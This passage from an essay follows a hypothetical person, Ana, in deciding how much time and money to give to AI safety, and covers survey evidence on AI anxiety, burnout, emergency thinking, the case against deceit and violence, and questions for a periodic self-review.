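It makes sense for Ana to keep her week as it is if she puts the risk near 1%, or if she thinks her help is as likely to do harm as good. She still gives $6,000 for malaria nets, because her reasons for helping people in poverty don't depend on AI. The same plan can be reasonable if she puts the risk at 50% but believes nobody can change the outcome.

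Giving five hours a week and some money fits her middle figure and her real doubt about whether she would be any use. She could work for three hours on Tuesday evenings and two on Sunday afternoons, and keep Saturdays for her friends. Her evening course takes up some of the other 25 hours. Her time replaces half of the usual gift, and the remaining 3,000 dollars goes to malaria nets unless a safety group can show her that it needs the money more. By June she will have worked about 130 hours, which should be enough to find out whether anyone uses what she produces.

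However likely she thinks catastrophe is, the career move is justified only if she also believes that the field can cut the risk by something like a whole percentage point and that she would do the job clearly better than the runner-up. If she believes both and puts the risk at 10%, she has a better reason to move than someone who puts it at 50% and believes neither. The job would cost her 15,000 dollars a year in pay, but it would leave her more free time than volunteering does. Her review would come at 32, before she has to decide whether to have a child.

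Ana chooses the five hours. Without a review date, she might work fifteen hours when the news was frightening and none when it was dull. So on the first day she sets a review for 1 June and writes down what would change her mind. If the group has used her work by then and would consider hiring her, she will apply for a job there. If nobody has used it, she will stop volunteering, take back her Tuesday evenings, and return to giving 6,000 dollars a year.

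## Recognising when worry about the risk is doing harm

Some worry is reasonable at a 10% risk, but it does harm when it makes Ana's life or judgement worse without making anyone safer. Even if she finds at her review on 1 June that people are using her work, she could still be sleeping badly, avoiding her friends or making poor decisions out of fear.

### What surveys and therapists report

In 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 3,400 American adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026). CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that the share among people aged 18 to 29 rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. These figures measure opinion, not illness, and worry about extinction is probably a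 small part of the concern. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, told the Washington Post that most distress about AI concerns more immediate things.

Hajek, Zwar and colleagues surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025 for *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (2025). People with more anxiety about AI also had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and of general anxiety (0.34). A correlation of 0.34 means that one score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The survey can't show whether fear of AI makes people anxious or whether anxious people fear many things, including AI. The scale's 21 statements are mostly about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and finding humanlike robots creepy. One mentions AI getting out of control, but none mentions extinction.

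In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported a more alarming finding, that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia feared death in connection with AI. This figure deserves little weight. They recruited volunteers through social media and gave them a general questionnaire about death, guilt and meaninglessness, adding a phrase about recent AI development before each statement. Someone who often worries about death could have agreed for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody answered the questionnaire without the added phrase for comparison. Nearly half the participants hadn't heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) used a more promising design with 1,151 adults, measuring fear of an AI revolt separately from fear of losing a job.

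Therapists noticed a change in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Jenny and Justin Matthews, who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson said she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports that when therapist Rachel Wood asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether clients raised existential worries about AI, about half said yes.

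These are anecdotes, and therapists mostly meet people who are already distressed. "Existential" can also mean several things. Wood says many people wonder what value they still have when AI does their work, which is painful but different from a fear of dying.

### Treating a possibility as a certainty

Uncertainty can be harder to live with than a definite answer, even a terrible one. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* suggests that catastrophic fears about AI may be stronger in people who tolerate uncertainty badly and tend to expect the worst.

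Friends can make the worry worse. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier group who acted on confident predictions of disaster that didn't come true. He blames a local "information cascade", in which people grow confident because those around them seem confident.

Ana may be making this mistake if she says "when" instead of "if", or can't name any evidence that would lower her estimate. She can check her feelings against the number she wrote down. At her middle figure, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is about 0.5%. If she wakes up most mornings convinced that it will happen within the year, she is overestimating that chance by a factor of nearly 200.

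An accurate estimate may not calm her, though. Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for what they fear. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, said he thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has already weighed it and concluded that the danger is serious. He suggests asking instead what purpose the fear serves. Fear prepares the body for a short burst of drastic action, and people can't work well in that state for years. He asks people to imagine a dial that controls how afraid they are. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said she would turn hers far down, though not to zero.

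Constantly checking the news keeps the fear going, partly because it can seem like a precaution. A New Hampshire mother of three with obsessive-compulsive disorder told a reporter that she had thought about AI almost nonstop for several days. She wrongly comes to believe that constant thinking will keep her safe. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control. Ana could read AI news once a week, before her Tuesday session, and lose almost nothing, since she can't act on most of it right away.

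### Guilt without a stopping point

The argument for giving up one Saturday applies equally to the next, so someone who feels guilty about every hour she doesn't work will never reach a point where she can stop. Guilt is also hard to give up because it often does make people work. Greenberg uses the term "dirty fuel" for motivation that works for a while but does a lot of psychological harm. He adds that people in a community that admires hard work may compete to exhaust themselves the most.

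His team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Respondents chose from a list of difficulties, and the median number they chose was six. These were some of the results:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
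| Having considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

About half (52%) said these difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. Very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

Only 60 to 110 people answered each question. Even with a random sample of 80, the true burnout figure could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower, and this sample wasn't random. People who were struggling may have been keener to respond, while those who had burned out and left the field were probably harder to reach. The survey does show that many people working to prevent extinction find it hard to stop, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the work is more exhausting than being a junior doctor or a researcher on a short contract.

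A common sign is what Greenberg calls boom and bust, in which someone works frantically out of fear, collapses, and starts again out of guilt about collapsing. Another is being unable to enjoy an evening off even when nothing urgent needs doing.

Ana's best protection is the limit of five hours a week that she set when she was calm. Once she reaches it, she doesn't have to decide again at eleven at night whether she has done enough. Her time off also has to be restful, so replacing her hour of scrolling with more work wouldn't help. Greenberg suggests replacing it with something that meets the same need and that she will be glad she did, such as a walk or a call to a friend.

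### What an emergency justifies

People who think AI may soon kill everyone often call the situation an emergency, and some stop exercising or seeing friends because of it. Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) argues that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

Skipping sleep, meals and housework frees up time now but leaves a person with more to make up later. That can help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but someone with a year to work will get more done by sleeping normally. People can go without some of these for longer than others, so someone might skip a week's cleaning to meet a deadline but shouldn't skip a week's sleep.

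Salamon's other test is whether someone has what she calls a map, an accurate idea of how to solve the problem. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows she needs money, and working long hours at a mind-numbing job may be worth it. When people don't know what will help, they should mostly protect their general abilities, such as health, curiosity, friendships and practical skills, even if time is short, because any of these might turn out to matter.

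By both tests, AI risk calls for a fairly normal life. Salamon wouldn't be surprised if the most dangerous period were only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She also thinks nobody has a good understanding of how to make AI safe. Many people who exhaust themselves on one project might, for all she knows, contribute as much by building up their abilities, even over five years. She allows that exhausting oneself is a more plausible choice for the few people with unusually good plans, though she has doubts even about them. Ana is a beginner who checks statistics, so she isn't one of those few.

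An emergency can also change someone's life for the better. Cancer suddenly put a friend of Salamon's back in touch with what mattered. After a shock like that, someone might face an awkward conversation she had been avoiding, or make friends now instead of later. Salamon would look at whether the changes add to someone's long-term abilities or use them up. It is a bad sign if the person lives on stimulants, has no time for exercise and can't take an interest in anything new.

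One reader of the essay admitted that emergencies attract them because every choice feels forced. During a house fire, for example, nobody has to decide whether to change careers. Ana should be suspicious of calling AI an emergency if doing so mainly saves her from difficult decisions.

The press has reported on people who went much further than Salamon advises. Rambler's *Нейросети сотрут нас всех* retells a Business Insider article about "Henry", a young AI safety researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 50%. He has given up romantic relationships for his work and gives a third of his income to AI safety groups. He designed a shelter that he said would cost $10,000, including three years of food, then decided to buy land in California for something more permanent. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* notes that "Henry" is a pseudonym.

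Salamon especially opposes shelving romance and children for the sake of AI work. She fears that people who put aside their deepest personal goals lose some of their ability to care about anything, though she says this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. As for the shelter, *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations, then going back to preventing the disaster. The preparations include enough food, water and medicine for a week or two, which would also be useful in a flood.

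### Using doom as an excuse

Another person in the Business Insider article said that fear of an AI apocalypse had led her to spend her savings, exercise less and try hard drugs. Reporters choose people like her and Henry because they are unusual, so the article can't show how many others live this way. Readers also can't tell how much of this she would have done without that fear.

It is also hard to tell when you are using the risk as an excuse. If Ana dislikes the gym, "we may all be dead by 2035" sounds like a better reason for not going than "I don't want to". The giveaway is that her estimate of the risk changes with the decision. She might talk as if it were 50% when she wants an expensive holiday, and 1% when an AI safety group asks her to give up a weekend.

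She can guard against this by applying the probability she wrote down to every decision, pleasant or not. By her middle estimate, she has a nearly 90% chance of being alive at 50 and still needing her knees. If she wants the holiday and can afford it, she can simply go. Mowshowitz agrees that people who expect a short future should do the most important things on their lists early. But he thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, and then starts to feel empty.

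### Dismissing the risk because it is unwelcome

The opposite mistake is to decide that the danger can't be real because it would be unbearable. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists avoidance of thoughts about death among the barriers that keep people from engaging with warnings of extinction. It also notes that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect such warnings to their own lives.

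Many people who reject the risk aren't avoiding the subject. Someone may have good reasons to think that people would contain a rogue AI system, and so reject Carlsmith's fifth premise. Someone who is avoiding the subject might instead say that worried researchers sound like a cult, or that some of them make money from fear. One company does sell ready-made shelters for $39,000, but its founder's motives don't affect what an AI system will do. People can check whether they are avoiding the subject by naming the premise they reject and saying what would change their minds.

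Mowshowitz thinks suppressing thoughts about the risk is far from the worst response, since it spares people despair and ruined finances. He may be right about people who can do nothing about AI and have no decisions that depend on it. Ana does have such decisions, but she can think about them carefully twice a year without dwelling on them every day.

### Why the stakes don't justify deceit or violence

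A lie can do more harm than good, even if it seems trivial when eight billion lives are at stake. Suppose Ana finds that an AI system misbehaves in 3 of 1,000 tests, and she thinks that reporting 30 would frighten politicians into acting. An undiscovered lie would do one unit of good, while a discovered one would do 20 units of harm, because opponents could then dismiss everything else her group had published. On average, the lie would do net harm if the chance of discovery is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Other researchers routinely repeat tests like hers, so the real chance is probably much higher.

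The lie could do harm even if nobody found out. If Ana is wrong about the danger, her false figures would keep other people from discovering her mistake. Salamon puts accurate trust in one another's words first among the resources she wants people to have as AI advances. Companies and governments can't agree to slow down together if they don't believe each other's reports.

Violence is much worse, and someone who reasons only from expected value should still reject it. Let *S* be the number of lives at stake, *a* the chance that an attack prevents a catastrophe, *b* the chance that it causes one that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and *c* the number of people it kills. Its expected effect in lives saved is:

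S × (a − b) − c

*S* multiplies the chance of making things worse as well as the chance of helping, so a large *S* does not justify every action, even though it makes *c* look small. If *a* is one in a million and *b* is two in a million, the attack causes 8,300 deaths in expectation, besides those of its victims, and a larger *S* would raise that number.

*b* is probably larger than *a*. A company can replace an engineer or a building, and after an attack it would probably work in greater secrecy. Governments might treat everyone who warns about AI as a threat. Employees who had been willing to criticise their company would have a reason to stay quiet. The public support that a slowdown requires could quickly disappear.

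People who consider breaking the rules also make mistakes, and an attack needs only one of them to act. Suppose 1,000 people ask themselves whether an attack would help, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly deciding that it would. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A firm rule against violence protects everyone from it, but only if the rule has no exception for people who feel sure, because the mistaken ones feel sure too.

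Nobody could reliably recognise a case in which the rule forbids the one act that would save everybody. Such a case is conceivable, but people who thought they had found one would nearly always be wrong. Apart from the calculation, an engineer has a right not to be killed, and a stranger's alarming forecast doesn't remove it. Even Greaves and MacAskill, who argue that high stakes create duties, exclude acts that violate serious constraints of this kind.

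These limits leave Ana free to protest, campaign, resign and publish true things that embarrass companies. If she has a plan she would hide from her friends, or begins to think of people at AI companies as obstacles, she should worry and tell someone who is likely to object. If anyone in her group talks seriously about hurting people, she should go to the police.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

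Worry could also do harm by distracting people from damage that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

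The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made.

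| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

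Only the fall of 0.42 supports the idea that talk of extinction is a distraction, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least right after they've read five headlines.

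Surveys of people's opinions are much weaker evidence about what they do than about what they think. Ana can become more worried about extinction and about fake pornography on the same day, but she can't spend the same evening on both. Newspaper space and legislative time are limited too. Ana cares about malaria as much as ever, yet she now gives 3,000 dollars a year to prevent it instead of 6,000. At 5,500 dollars a life, that is about one child's life every two years. Her AI work may be worth more than that, but a survey of her opinions wouldn't detect the loss.

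Campaigners might not have to choose between the two subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their study tested messages on 1,063 people. Like the headline experiments, it measured reactions to words, and several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI. Ana can talk about jobs if she believes what she says about them, but she shouldn't pretend that jobs are her main worry if they aren't.

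### Questions for each review

Ana adds a page to the notes she will read on 1 June. She won't wait until then if she has slept badly for weeks, or if worry gives her a tight chest or trouble breathing. She will see a doctor. Otherwise she will answer these questions in writing and show the answers to a friend who doesn't work on AI:

1. What probability am I using, over how many years, and what evidence has changed it since last time?
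2. Have I used the same number for the decisions I enjoyed and the ones I didn't?
3. Did I stop at five hours a week? If not, did anyone use what I produced in the extra time?
4. How am I sleeping, and when did I last spend an evening with friends without bringing up AI?
5. What have I given up "for now", and on what date will I take it back?
6. Which step of the argument do I find weakest, and have I read anyone who disagrees with me about it?
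7. Have I exaggerated anything, or made a plan that I would hide from people I respect?
8. What has this work replaced, and would I still make that exchange?
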